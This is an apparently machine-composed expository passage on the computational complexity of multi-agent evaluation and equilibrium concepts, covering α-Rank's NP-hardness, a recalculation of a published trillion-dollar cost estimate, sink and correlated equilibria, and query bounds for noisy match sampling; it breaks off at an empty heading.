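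If all players receive the same payoff, u(s), in each profile s, as in the card game, every profile's share is proportional to e^((m−1)αu(s)). To see why, let t be a profile that differs from s in one player's strategy. The process tries the change from s to t as often as the change back, so equal numbers of moves go in each direction if

share(s) × ρ(u(t) − u(s)) = share(t) × ρ(u(s) − u(t)).

By the formula for the ratio, this holds when share(t) / share(s) = e^((m−1)α(u(t) − u(s))). All such pairs satisfy this condition if each profile s has a share proportional to e^((m−1)αu(s)). The flow between any two profiles is then equal in both directions, so the shares stay constant. Since the process has only one stationary distribution, these shares must be that distribution.

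A formula can now be turned into a game:

1. For each variable, create a player with two strategies, "true" and "false". A profile then gives a value to every variable.
2. Pay every player 1 if the values satisfy the formula, and 0 if they do not.
3. Find the top-ranked profile and substitute its values into the formula.

If the formula has a solution, each solution's share is e^((m−1)α) times the share of any profile that is not a solution, so a solution ranks first. If the top-ranked profile doesn't satisfy the formula, the formula has no solution. The formula describes the game, and each payoff is quick to compute from it. A polynomial-time algorithm that finds the top-ranked profile would therefore solve satisfiability in polynomial time. The proof works for every α above 0 and every population size of at least two, and it needs only two strategies per player.

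For example, the formula

x and (not x or not y) and (y or z)

has only one solution, in which x is true, y is false and z is true. Its game has three players and eight profiles. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, the solution's share is e^4.9 ≈ 134.3 times that of each other profile. It therefore gets 134.3 / (134.3 + 7), or about 95%, and the other seven profiles get about 0.7% each.

The transition probabilities confirm this. The process moves from the solution to any one neighbouring profile with probability 0.000238, and back with probability 0.0319. Multiplying each probability by the share of the profile where the move starts gives 0.000226 in both directions.

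### What the proof implies

The proof is consistent with α-Rank's polynomial bound for listed games. A payoff table for a formula with n variables has 2^n profiles, so writing it out would take exponential time, and the translation would no longer be a polynomial-time reduction. If the table is part of the input, α-Rank finds the top profile in polynomial time, so the problem can be NP-hard only if P = NP.

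Yang and colleagues were right to suspect that first place is hard to verify in games with a short description. A profile that does not satisfy the formula ties for first place only if no profile satisfies it, so verifying that it ranks first means proving that the formula has no solution.

Approximating the ranking is still hard in the worst case. With 20 variables, one solution and the same settings as before, the solution ranks first but has only 0.013% of the stationary distribution, because the rest is spread over more than a million other profiles. Random draws from the distribution would rarely include it. However, evaluators are supposed to use a large α, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.41 increases the solution's share to 99.8%. More generally, setting α to n/(m − 1) gives the solutions a combined share of at least 70% whenever any exist. A fast method of drawing profiles with roughly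 the right frequencies would therefore solve satisfiability with high probability after a few draws.

α-Rank compares less favourably with Nash equilibrium in these games than in listed ones. An algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium by evaluating any profile and the n profiles that differ from it in one player's strategy. If any of these profiles has a payoff of 1, it is an equilibrium, because no player can get more. If they all have a payoff of 0, the original profile is an equilibrium, because no player can gain by changing alone. With 20 players this takes at most 21 evaluations, while finding α-Rank's top profile is as hard as solving the formula.

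This happens because a Nash equilibrium can have a low payoff, whereas α-Rank has to find the profile with the highest payoff. Finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff would be just as hard as finding α-Rank's top profile. The result also applies to every algorithm that computes α-Rank's top profile exactly, including the replacement that Yang and colleagues propose. They acknowledge that its worst-case guarantees are similar to the original's.

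They also wrote that if their conjecture were correct, they did not see how α-Rank could handle more than a small number of agents. NP-hardness alone does not imply that limit. Modern satisfiability solvers handle many formulas with thousands of variables. For games built from such formulas, a solver could find the top-ranked profile without constructing the Markov chain.

### Checking the trillion-dollar estimate

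Yang and colleagues estimated the cost in dollars because they expected readers to dispute the theoretical arguments. They assumed that the evaluator already has every payoff and counted only the arithmetic needed to build the transition matrix. Each of the k^N profiles allows N(k − 1) changes of strategy. For each change, they counted nine operations to compute its probability and one more towards computing the probability of staying put, which gives 10 × k^N × N × (k − 1) operations.

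For hardware, they chose an Nvidia Tesla K80, a graphics processor that performs at most 5.6 trillion operations per second, at a rental price of $0.90 an hour. With 20 players and eight strategies each, the calculation is:

- 10 × 8²⁰ × 20 × 7 ≈ 1.61 × 10²¹ operations
- at 5.6 × 10¹² operations per second, about 2.88 × 10⁸ seconds, or 80,000 hours
- at $0.90 an hour, about $72,000.

The published figure, one trillion dollars, is about 14 million times higher. It appears in both the March 2020 preprint and the AAMAS version, which use the same formula, speed and price. Counting every entry in the matrix, including the zeros, does not explain the difference, because at ten operations per entry the cost would be about 6 × 10²⁰ dollars. Real programs run below a processor's maximum speed, but even at 1% of that speed the cost would be only $7.2 million.

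The same formula gives very different costs for other sizes of game:

| Players | Strategies per player | Cost of building the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | Less than $0.0001 |
| 10 | 100 | $44 million |
| 20 | 8 | $72,000 |
| 27 | 8 | $204 billion |
| 28 | 8 | $1.7 trillion |

At the corrected price, the cost of ranking players with eight strategies each passes a trillion dollars at 28 players instead of 20. The 14-million-fold error in the price changes the maximum number of players by only about eight because each additional player multiplies the cost by more than eight. The claim in the preprint's abstract that a trillion dollars would cover only "tens of agents" therefore still holds. The paper's other claim, that α-Rank is infeasible for more than ten agents on a reasonable budget, depends on how many strategies each agent has.

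A game with 20 players and eight strategies each is still impractical to rank, mainly because of the cost of playing the matches rather than the arithmetic. If playing each profile once took one second on the same processor, filling in the payoff table would cost about $288 trillion. Yang and colleagues note that they also left out the cost of storing the matrix. Its non-zero entries would take up about 1.3 billion terabytes at eight bytes each, which would cost $13 billion even at $10 a terabyte.

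### Whether the payoff costs include training

Yang and colleagues also estimated the money and computing time needed to obtain the payoffs in the original α-Rank experiments. For Go, they estimated up to $207 million and 1.9 million days on a single processor, or more than 5,000 years. They estimated $352,000 for chess, $4,100 for simulated football and $420 for two-player Leduc poker.

They describe each figure as the cost of running one profile multiplied by the number of profiles. However, they calculated the cost of a profile from how many processors were used in training and for how long. When they couldn't find that information, they estimated the number of operations from the neural network's design, including backward propagation, which networks use when learning but not when playing. Most of the large figures are therefore estimates of what it cost to create the programs.

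The multipliers also suggest that the table counts training costs. For Go, the table multiplies the cost by seven, the number of programs, although there are 21 possible pairings. For chess, it multiplies by one, although the experiment compared 56 programs with 1,540 pairings, all of them snapshots from a single training run. For football, it multiplies by ten, the number of programs. Only the two poker rows use the number of profiles, which is nine for Leduc poker and 256 for four-player Kuhn poker.

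Someone ranking existing programs does not have to pay to train them again. If a game of Go took an hour on a K80, playing 1,000 games for each of the 21 pairings would cost about $19,000. Matches can also cost more than training. At the same price and length, 1,000 games for each pairing of the chess programs would cost about $1.4 million, four times the figure in the table.

Training costs rise with the number of programs, whereas match costs rise with the number of profiles. A pool of 50 poker programs requires at most 50 training runs however many seats the table has, but adding a fifth seat multiplies the number of profiles by 50. An estimate based on training is therefore weak evidence of the exponential growth that Yang and colleagues wanted to demonstrate. They add that noisy results would require repeated matches, which would increase the figures further, but the programs do not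 need to be retrained for each repeat.

The dollar amounts also don't match the stated rental price. Dividing cost by time gives about $4.50 an hour for Go and chess and $2.40 for football, compared with the $0.90 used for the matrix. At $0.90 an hour, 1.9 million days of computing for Go would cost about $41 million.

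## Games given by a short description

How a game is described can determine whether sink equilibria or Nash equilibria are easier to find. When every payoff is listed, Hakim and colleagues find all the sink equilibria in nearly linear time, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. When each player has a small payoff table covering only a few neighbours, finding a Nash equilibrium is still PPAD-complete, but finding the sink equilibria is PSPACE-complete.

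Polynomial memory is enough to solve any problem in PPAD, so a fast algorithm for sink equilibria in these games would also give one for Nash equilibria. Nobody knows how to turn a fast algorithm for Nash equilibria into one for sink equilibria.

### Graphs and circuits

Michael Kearns, Michael Littman and Satinder Singh introduced graphical games in 2001. In a graphical game, each player is a point on a graph, and a line joins two players if either one's choice can affect the other's payoff. Each player's table covers only their own strategies and those of their neighbours. The ring of 20 market stalls is a graphical game in which everyone has two neighbours. If each player has at most d neighbours, the tables together hold at most N × k^(d+1) numbers, a total that grows in proportion to N when d is fixed.

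Circuit games are more general. A circuit is a fixed network of "and", "or" and "not" gates. In a circuit game, a circuit takes every player's strategy as input and outputs the payoffs. Circuits can express any payoff rule that a computer can evaluate quickly, including rules under which every player affects every other. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, show how to turn any graphical game into a circuit game with two strategies per player. They replace a player who has eight strategies with seven players, arranged like the matches of a knockout tournament with eight entrants. Each of the seven chooses left or right, and their choices together select one of the eight strategies. Replacing each of the 20 stalls this way gives a game with 140 players.

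### A long cycle in a small game

Three players are enough for a sink equilibrium that is not a single profile. In a well-known game due to Jordan, each player chooses 0 or 1. Player 1 earns 1 by matching player 2, player 2 earns 1 by matching player 3, and player 3 earns 1 by differing from player 1. If all three choose 0, player 3 gains by switching, then player 2 does, and so on:

000 → 001 → 011 → 111 → 110 → 100 → 000

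In the two remaining profiles, 010 and 101, every player gains by switching, and every switch leads into the cycle. The six profiles in the cycle therefore form the only sink equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) reports that two standard models of learning converge to this cycle and not to the Nash equilibrium, where every player chooses at random and has an expected payoff of 1/2. On the cycle, two of the three players earn 1 at any moment, so the average payoff is 2/3.

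A circuit can make such a cycle exponentially long. Suppose there are two groups of n players, each player chooses 0 or 1, and each group's choices spell out a string of n bits. A Gray code lists all the n-bit strings in an order where each differs from the next in one bit, such as 00, 01, 11, 10. The first group moves to the next string in the code, and the second group then catches up. With two players per group, the cycle is:

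00|00 → 01|00 → 01|01 → 11|01 → 11|11 → 10|11 → 10|10 → 00|10 → 00|00

This behaviour comes from payoffs that depend on the two profiles a player can choose between once the others have chosen. If only one of the two is on the cycle, the player earns 1 there and 0 in the other. If both are on the cycle, the player earns 1 in the later one and 0 in the earlier one. If neither is, the player earns 1 for option 0 and 0 for option 1. Nobody on the cycle gains by leaving it, and play from anywhere else soon reaches it, so the cycle is the only sink equilibrium.

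With 100 players in each group, the circuit only has to compare strings of 100 bits and work out the next one in the code. The cycle has 2^101 profiles, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. If a change in payoffs reverses one arrow on the cycle, the profile where that arrow started becomes a pure Nash equilibrium. Every other profile can reach it, so it is the only sink. So whether the all-zero profile lies in a sink can depend on an arrow 10³⁰ steps away.

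### Deciding whether a profile lies in a sink

A sink of that size is too long to write out, so researchers usually study whether a given profile belongs to any sink equilibrium. Fabrikant and Papadimitriou (2008), in *The complexity of game dynamics*, proved that deciding this is PSPACE-hard for graphical games and for a game based on BGP, the protocol that networks on the internet use to choose routes. Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009), in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink equilibria*, extended the result to several other families, including congestion games whose players have different weights, and anonymous games, where payoffs depend on how many others choose each strategy but not on who they are.

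The proofs replace the counter with an arbitrary computer program. A program with n bits of memory can run for about 2^n steps before it halts or repeats itself, and deciding whether it ever halts is PSPACE-complete. In Mirrokni and Skopalik's congestion game, one player's strategy records the program's internal state, another's records which memory cell it is reading, and one more player per cell records the symbol stored there. A "transition" player reads these values and then occupies resources so that the other players do worse if they keep a value that should change. A few auxiliary players coordinate these moves. Each step of the program takes ten stages, and at almost every stage the payoffs determine which player moves and to which strategy.

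If the program reaches its halting state, the transition player can choose a strategy called Halt, after which no player gains by changing strategy. Before building the game, Mirrokni and Skopalik modify the program so that it erases its memory and starts again instead of looping forever. Play therefore keeps returning to the starting profile if the program never halts, and the profile lies in a sink equilibrium exactly in that case. The problem is in PSPACE because polynomial memory is enough to decide whether one profile can reach another, even in an exponentially large graph.

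Approximating how often play visits each profile doesn't make ranking the profiles easier in the worst case. A random sequence of best responses reaches a sink with probability 1, so a profile outside every sink has long-run probability 0. Any method that could reliably distinguish zero from non-zero probabilities would answer the PSPACE-hard question.

Mirrokni and Skopalik's theorem depends on how ties are treated. A player who stores a symbol in their game is usually indifferent between symbols, and the proof needs that player to keep the stored one. α-Rank lets players switch between equally good strategies, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Hakim and colleagues also count ties as arrows, and they cite Fabrikant and Papadimitriou for their PSPACE result. The Gray-code game has no ties, so its exponentially long cycles do not depend on this choice.

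Computer scientists often object to Nash equilibria on the grounds that players could not find one. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (2008), quote Kamal Jain's version: "If your PC cannot find it, then neither can the market." Players can reach a sink equilibrium just by following the arrows, whether or not anyone can compute it in advance, but they may take too long for this to answer the objection. If the program in Mirrokni and Skopalik's game halts after 2^100 steps, the players need at least that many moves to get from the starting profile to the equilibrium. Hakim and colleagues do not claim that their method works for short descriptions, and they list finding a practical way around PSPACE-completeness as an open problem.

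A sink with only one profile is a pure Nash equilibrium, provided that no tie leads out of it. Deciding whether a graphical game has a pure Nash equilibrium is NP-complete, which is probably easier than the general question about sinks. The difficulty depends on how many neighbours players have. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) considers games in which every player has m strategies and at most Δ neighbours, where m is at least e(Δ² + 1) and e ≈ 2.718. The problem is in P for m up to 27 and NP-complete from m = 28. Three neighbours require at least 10e ≈ 27.2 strategies, so players with 27 or fewer strategies have at most two neighbours each and form chains and rings. An algorithm can solve these games by working along each chain or ring, and the same method works for the 20 stalls.

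### Checking and finding a Nash equilibrium

In a graphical game, it is easy to check whether a list of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium. An algorithm finds a stall's expected payoff by adding up the 512 entries in the stall's table, each weighted by its probability. In a circuit game, even checking whether the list is an equilibrium can be hard.

Schoenebeck and Vadhan build a game from any logical formula. If the formula has 40 variables, player 1 earns 1/2 by choosing 0. By choosing 1, they earn 1 if the choices of 40 other players satisfy the formula, and 0 if not. Those 40 play a matching game in pairs, and its only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0 or 1 with equal probability. Player 1 can therefore choose 1 in equilibrium only if at least half of the 1.1 trillion possible assignments satisfy the formula. This makes checking an equilibrium as hard as counting a formula's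 solutions, which is probably much harder than finding a single solution.

This difficulty comes from demanding precision. An algorithm can try about 6,100 random assignments and tell, with 99.9% confidence, an equilibrium from a profile where player 1 could gain more than 0.05. Schoenebeck and Vadhan show that random sampling works for any fixed error if each player has two strategies. It fails if a player has exponentially many strategies, because there are too many deviations to test. For example, a single player might choose between a safe payoff of 0 and the output of a circuit on any 40-bit input. Taking the safe payoff is an equilibrium exactly if no input makes the circuit output 1, and checking that is coNP-complete, or as hard as proving that a formula has no solution.

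Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in a graphical game is PPAD-complete even if each player has two strategies and only three others affect their payoff. The lawyer construction from the proof for listed games shows why the short description does not make the problem harder. In the earlier example with 3,000 players and four lawyers, an equilibrium has 6,000 probabilities in both versions of the game, so an equilibrium of the lawyers' game can be translated back to the original. But the response graph shrinks from 2^3000 profiles to about 5 × 10¹², which is too small to contain the long paths that make sinks hard to find.

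Rubinstein proved that finding an approximate equilibrium of a circuit game remains PPAD-hard for a fixed error of 10⁻⁸ and 10,000 strategies per player. Every strategy a player uses must have a payoff within that error of the best one. His games have two groups of players. Each member of the first group tries to match a partner in the second, and each member of the second tries to match one coordinate of a function computed from the first group's choices. In equilibrium, the first group's choices are close to a fixed point of the function, and finding such a point is PPAD-hard. This construction avoids the averaging step that limited earlier proofs to errors that shrink as the game grows.

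All of Rubinstein's hard games have pure equilibria. If the payoffs were listed, an algorithm could find one by scanning the table. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from the short description, as it does for sinks.

### Why correlated equilibria stay easy

By contrast, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed how to compute a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for graphical games, congestion games, anonymous games and several other families. Their method needs a fast way to compute any player's expected payoff when everyone randomises independently. In graphical games, this computation is fast because each payoff table is small. In a congestion game, an algorithm can add the players one at a time and track the probability that a given number of them use each road. Circuit games do not allow a fast computation in general, as the example with 40 variables shows.

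The standard linear program for the ring of stalls has an unknown for every profile but only 20 × 8 × 7 = 1,120 conditions, one for each stall and each possible switch from one price to another. By the duality theorem of linear programming, either a correlated equilibrium exists or a second system of inequalities has a solution. The second system has only 1,120 unknowns. Each one, y_p(i, j), can be read as the rate at which player p switches from strategy i to strategy j. The system requires that in every profile s

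Σ_p Σ_j y_p(s_p, j) × (p's gain from switching from s_p to j) ≥ 1.

No rates satisfy this. For any rates, let each player independently choose strategies with the long-run frequencies that switching at those rates would produce. Further switching leaves these frequencies unchanged, so it cannot change anyone's average payoff. The left-hand side therefore averages 0 over the profiles, so it cannot be at least 1 in all of them.

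For example, suppose each driver in the game with two drivers at a crossing switches from stop to go at rate 1 and from go to stop at rate 3. In the long run, each chooses go with probability 1/4.

| Profile | Probability | Left-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 9/16 | 2 |
| Row goes, column stops | 3/16 | −8 |
| Row stops, column goes | 3/16 | −8 |
| Both go | 1/16 | 30 |

For example, when both players stop, each gains 1 by going, at rate 1, for a total of 2. The average over the four profiles is (18 − 24 − 24 + 30)/16 = 0.

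This proves that a correlated equilibrium exists but does not identify one. To find one, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden run Khachiyan's linear-programming algorithm, the ellipsoid method, on the second system, even though they know it has no solution. At each step, the method tests the rates at the centre of the region where a solution could lie. The argument above gives a set of independent mixed strategies showing that these rates are not a solution, and the method uses it to shrink the region. After polynomially many steps, the region is too small to contain a solution.

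By then the algorithm has collected a list of sets of mixed strategies that together rule out every choice of rates. By duality again, some weighted combination of these sets is a correlated equilibrium. A linear program with one unknown per set finds the weights.

The answer is short because it does not list the probability of each profile. To use it, a mediator picks one of the sets according to the weights, then draws each player's strategy independently using the probabilities in that set. With 1,120 conditions, at most 1,121 sets need positive weight. For the stalls, each set contains 160 probabilities, so about 180,000 numbers are enough to describe the whole equilibrium.

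Noah Stein, Pablo Parrilo and Asuman Ozdaglar later showed that rounding can prevent the algorithm from finding an exact equilibrium. *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2013) solved this by making each cut from a single profile. If the left-hand side averages 0, some profile has a value of 0 or less, and an algorithm can find one by fixing one player's strategy at a time. In the crossing game, the average is −0.5 if the row driver stops and 1.5 if the row driver goes, so the algorithm picks stop. The value is then 2 if the column driver stops and −8 if the column driver goes, so it picks go. For the stalls, the final answer is a list of at most 1,121 profiles with their probabilities.

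Both algorithms require each player's strategies to be few enough to list, which excludes many long games where a strategy is a complete plan of play. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* shows that computing a correlated equilibrium in concave quadratic games, a class with continuous strategies, is as hard as finding the fixed point of a map that brings all points closer together.

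### Choosing a good correlated equilibrium

The algorithms find some correlated equilibrium, but they don't let the user choose which one. In the cooperative card game, it could be the one in which both seats always use the worse program. Finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in many of the same games.

The proof that no rates can work fails when the linear program also has to maximise the total payoff. The second system then has an extra unknown, z, which acts as a limit on the total. Even if all the rates are 0, checking a proposed z means deciding whether any profile has a total payoff above it. The same kind of search makes α-Rank's top profile hard to find when all players share a payoff. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that finding a correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard for congestion games and for graphical games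 in which each player has few neighbours. It takes polynomial time for anonymous games and for graphical games whose graphs are close enough to a tree, including rings such as the 20 stalls.

Siddharth Barman and Katrina Ligett proved a stronger limit in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*. For succinct games in general, it is NP-hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium whose total payoff is even slightly better than that of the worst such equilibrium. The result also holds for approximate equilibria and for correlated equilibria. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm that works for all these games can guarantee a better total payoff than the worst equilibrium gives.

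α-Rank's top profile is NP-hard to find in graphical games too. Given a logical formula, let each variable's player earn 1 for every satisfied clause that mentions the variable. A switch then changes the player's payoff by exactly as much as it changes the total number of satisfied clauses. The shares follow the same formula as in a game with shared payoffs, with that total in place of the payoff, so the top-ranked profile satisfies as many clauses as possible. The tables stay small because satisfiability is NP-hard even if each variable appears in only a few clauses.

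The table below compares the results. In the circuit games in the last column, each player has few enough strategies to list. For games with three or more players, "a Nash equilibrium" means an approximate one.

| Task | Listed game | Graphical game with few neighbours | Circuit game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete | PPAD-hard |
| Check a Nash equilibrium precisely | Polynomial | Polynomial | As hard as counting solutions |
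| Decide whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Decide whether a profile is in a sink equilibrium | Nearly linear | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Find α-Rank's top profile | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find some correlated equilibrium | Polynomial | Polynomial | Expected payoffs too hard to compute for this method |
| Find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |

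## Ranking from a simulator and by approximate solvers

An algorithm can use a short description of a game to compute unmeasured payoffs, but an evaluator who has only a simulator may have to search for them by running profiles. Consider the game where one secret profile gives everyone a payoff of 1 and all the others give 0. With 20 players and two strategies each, it has 1,048,576 profiles. Finding the secret one takes about 524,000 runs on average, and 10,000 runs find it about 1% of the time. This bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, and it also applies to finding α-Rank's top profile, which is the secret one.

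### Equilibria that take few runs

Correlated equilibria are much cheaper to find. Players can reach an approximate one by keeping track of how much better each of their strategies would have done. Goldberg and Roth (2013), in *Bounds for the Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria*, describe a version that finds coarse correlated equilibria:

1. Each player gives every strategy a weight of 1.
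2. Each player draws a strategy with probability proportional to its weight.
3. The algorithm runs the resulting profile, and also every profile that differs from it in one player's strategy.
4. Each player raises the weights of strategies that did well against the others' draws, and the players return to step 2.

The algorithm outputs the list of profiles drawn in step 2, each with equal probability. In the cooperative card game, suppose the first seat draws A and the second draws B. The algorithm runs AB, BB and AA. It finds that the first seat would have scored 1 with B, and that the second would have scored 2 with A, so it raises those two weights.

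Hart and Nisan (2013), in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, give a bound for a similar procedure that finds approximate correlated equilibria. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it needs at most 32Nk ln(2Nk)/ε² payoff queries on average. For ε = 0.1 this gives:

| Players | Strategies per player | Profiles | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.05 million | 561,000 |
| 40 | 2 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.3 million |
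| 20 | 8 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 2.95 million |

The saving is small for 20 players with two strategies each but becomes enormous as the game grows. Hart and Nisan show that such a saving is unusual for a linear program. Suppose someone has to divide a total weight of 1 among a million items so that the weighted average of their coefficients is at least 0. One coefficient is 1 and the rest are −3. Even if an error of 1/2 is allowed, the answer must put at least 5/8 of the weight on the item with coefficient 1, so the solver has to search for that item. The linear program for correlated equilibria can have as many unknowns, yet a few queries are enough.

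The procedure has to be both random and approximate. Hart and Nisan proved that a deterministic algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in the number of players, even for a fixed error below 1/2. Finding an exact correlated equilibrium also takes exponential work, measured by the queries and the length of the answer together. This doesn't contradict the exact, deterministic algorithms for games with short descriptions, which can compute a player's expected payoff when everyone randomises. An evaluator with a simulator might have to run all k^N profiles to learn one such payoff exactly.

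The bound depends on how error is defined. Hart and Nisan's count is for error measured as the gain from replacing one strategy with another. A stricter definition measures the total gain from replacing every strategy at once, which can be up to k times larger. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) meets the stricter definition with Nk × (log Nk)^(O(1/ε)) queries. This is nearly proportional to Nk for a fixed ε, but at ε = 0.1 the second factor is about 11 million for 20 players with eight strategies each, even if the constant hidden in the exponent is 1.

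For players with two strategies each, Goldberg and Roth reduced the growth to roughly log N. Each run gives every player's payoff, so the algorithm can use the same sample of runs for all players. However, their bound is proportional to 1/ε⁵ instead of 1/ε². With their constants and ε = 0.1, it is smaller than Hart and Nisan's only with more than 10,000 players.

None of this helps an evaluator who wants the best profile. In the secret-profile game with eight strategies per player, the procedure almost certainly finds only payoffs of 0. It then returns a list of zero-payoff profiles, which is a correct correlated equilibrium.

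### Approximate Nash equilibria

The secret-profile game also has Nash equilibria that are easy to find, but some games do not. Babichenko (2013) proved in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium can take a number of queries exponential in the number of players, even for a randomised algorithm. He used a long hidden path among the corners of a high-dimensional cube to build a game in which every approximate equilibrium reveals where the path ends. In these approximate equilibria, every strategy that a player uses must have an expected payoff within ε of the best one's.

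Chen, Cheng and Tang (2015), in *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria*, extended the result to ordinary approximate equilibria, with a bound of 2^(cN/log N) for some constant c. According to *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018), later work removed the logarithm. Running all 2^N profiles is therefore optimal in the worst case, up to the constant in the exponent.

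That constant matters for games of realistic size. For players with two strategies, Babichenko proved a lower bound of 2^(N/22170) queries at an error of about one in 14 million. With 20 players this is barely more than one query, and it reaches a million only at about 443,000 players. When each player has 3,609 strategies, his bound reaches a million queries at 293 players. He describes the constants as poor and leaves improving them open. These theorems rule out a method that is fast for every number of players, but they don't show whether a 20-player evaluation is feasible.

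They also do not apply to games with short descriptions. Goldberg and Roth showed that if p bits are enough to describe the game, a number of queries polynomial in N, k and p is enough to find an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their algorithm keeps a list of every game consistent with the results so far. It builds a trial game in which each payoff is the median over the list, finds an equilibrium of it, and runs profiles sampled near that equilibrium. If the results match the trial game, the equilibrium is probably an approximate equilibrium of the real game too. If a result doesn't match, it eliminates at least half of the list, so this can happen at most p times.

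The algorithm makes a polynomial number of queries, but its computation is not polynomial, because the initial list can contain 2^p games and the algorithm has to solve a trial game in every round. The query bound can also be much higher than necessary. If each of the 10,240 payoffs in the ring of market stalls takes eight bits, the bound at ε = 0.1 is about 6 billion runs, while someone who knows about the ring can learn every payoff in 10,240 runs.

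### How many noisy matches α-Rank needs

So far, one run has been enough to learn a profile's payoffs. Real matches involve chance, and Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, worked out how many α-Rank needs. At very large α, the ranking depends only on which of two payoffs is larger. Suppose payoffs lie between −M and M, and any two of a player's strategies differ by at least Δ against the same choices by the others. Then the whole response graph is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the evaluator plays each profile more than

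(8M²/Δ²) × ln(2N × k^N / δ)

times. The table uses M = 1, δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.04. If a win pays 1 and a loss pays −1, this Δ is a difference of two percentage points in the chance of winning.

| Game | Profiles | Matches per profile | Total matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 10 programs | 100 | 45,000 | 4.5 million |
| 4 players, 50 programs | 6.25 million | 104,000 | 6.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 20 players, 8 programs | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 241,000 | 2.8 × 10²³ |

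The number of matches per profile grows slowly because the number of profiles appears only inside the logarithm, so almost all of the increase comes from having more profiles to play. Larger pools also make the gaps between payoffs smaller. Fifty payoffs between −1 and 1 cannot all be more than 2/49, or about 0.041, apart, so the third column has to rise roughly with the square of the number of programs.

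Rowland and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of matches needed for finite α, but it is far too large to use. For two players with two programs each, payoffs between −1 and 1, a population of 50 and α = 0.1, the bound requires about 1.6 × 10²⁰ matches per profile to get every share within 0.1 of its true value. In their experiments, around 1,000 matches per profile gave reasonably accurate rankings for a football game with ten programs and for three-player Kuhn poker with three programs per player. They simulated the noise by drawing winners at random from a known payoff table, so they could compare each ranking with the true one.

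An evaluator rarely knows Δ in advance, so the paper proposes an adaptive method, ResponseGraphUCB. It lists every pair of payoffs that α-Rank has to compare and puts a confidence interval around each estimate. It keeps playing profiles from unresolved pairs and removes a pair once its two intervals no longer overlap. If two payoffs are exactly equal, their intervals may overlap forever, so the guarantee excludes ties.

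The football game has only 100 profiles but 900 comparisons, and the stricter versions of the method reached their limit of 100,000 matches. When Rowland and colleagues required high confidence, three versions used most of their matches on a few nearly even pairs and left many easy ones unresolved. Accepting a higher chance of error on each pair reduced the total number of errors. On small random games, a looser stopping rule with tighter intervals needed about a tenth as many matches as the other versions, but these games excluded results close to 50–50.

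Adaptive sampling can reduce the number of matches per profile, but ResponseGraphUCB still has to play every profile at least once, because each belongs to at least one comparison. For 20 players with eight programs each, that requires at least 1.15 × 10¹⁸ matches.

Rowland and colleagues also showed how to turn intervals for payoffs into an interval for each profile's share. They find the ends of that interval by choosing the directions of the uncertain arrows that make the share as large or as small as possible. Similar problems are NP-hard when the choices constrain one another, but they proved that the constraints can be dropped here without changing the answer. Standard methods then solve the problem in time polynomial in the number of profiles.

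### Choosing matches and filling in the rest

ResponseGraphUCB can waste matches on comparisons that don't affect the ranking. If one program beats all the others, it gets the entire share at large α, but ResponseGraphUCB still has to determine which of two weak, nearly even programs is better. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021) instead chooses matches by their expected effect on the ranking. Its algorithm keeps a probability distribution over payoff tables. For each possible match, it simulates several results, updates the distribution for each, and estimates how uncertain the ranking would still be. It then plays the match expected to leave the least uncertainty.

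This method plays fewer matches but needs more computation. In a game with a 4 × 4 payoff table, the algorithm considers ten possible results for each of the 16 entries and draws 500 tables per result, so it computes α-Rank 80,000 times to choose one entry. If each computation took a millisecond, that would take 80 seconds. This is reasonable for chess games, which Rashid and colleagues say can last 40 minutes. At the four-seat poker table with 50 programs, the same settings would require 31 billion computations of α-Rank to choose one entry, each with 6.25 million states.

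They report that the method is competitive with ResponseGraphUCB, and that it improves when the evaluator can supply prior knowledge, such as which programs are likely to get similar results. A version that needs less computation replaces the estimate of uncertainty with a measure of how far the expected result would move the distribution over rankings.

Low-rank completion goes further by estimating the results of most matches instead of playing them. A matrix has rank r if every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows. Two-player payoff tables are often close to low rank because programs with similar abilities get similar results. A 1,000 × 1,000 table of rank 10 has a million entries but only 19,900 degrees of freedom. Rowland and colleagues tried such a method on two-player games with wins and losses. In 2021, Yali Du and co-authors showed that a number of entries proportional to kr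 log k is enough for a good α-Rank estimate in two-player games. For this table, with k = 1,000 and r = 10, kr log k is about 69,000, before multiplying by a constant.

Low rank alone does not guarantee that the missing entries can be filled in from a sample. A two-player table with a single 1 in an unknown cell and 0 everywhere else has rank 1, yet an evaluator who sees a few thousand zeros cannot tell where the 1 is. Completion works only when the information is spread across the table, so that each measured entry helps predict the others. Small errors in the filled-in entries can also reverse an arrow when the two payoffs it compares are nearly equal.

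### How αα-Rank works

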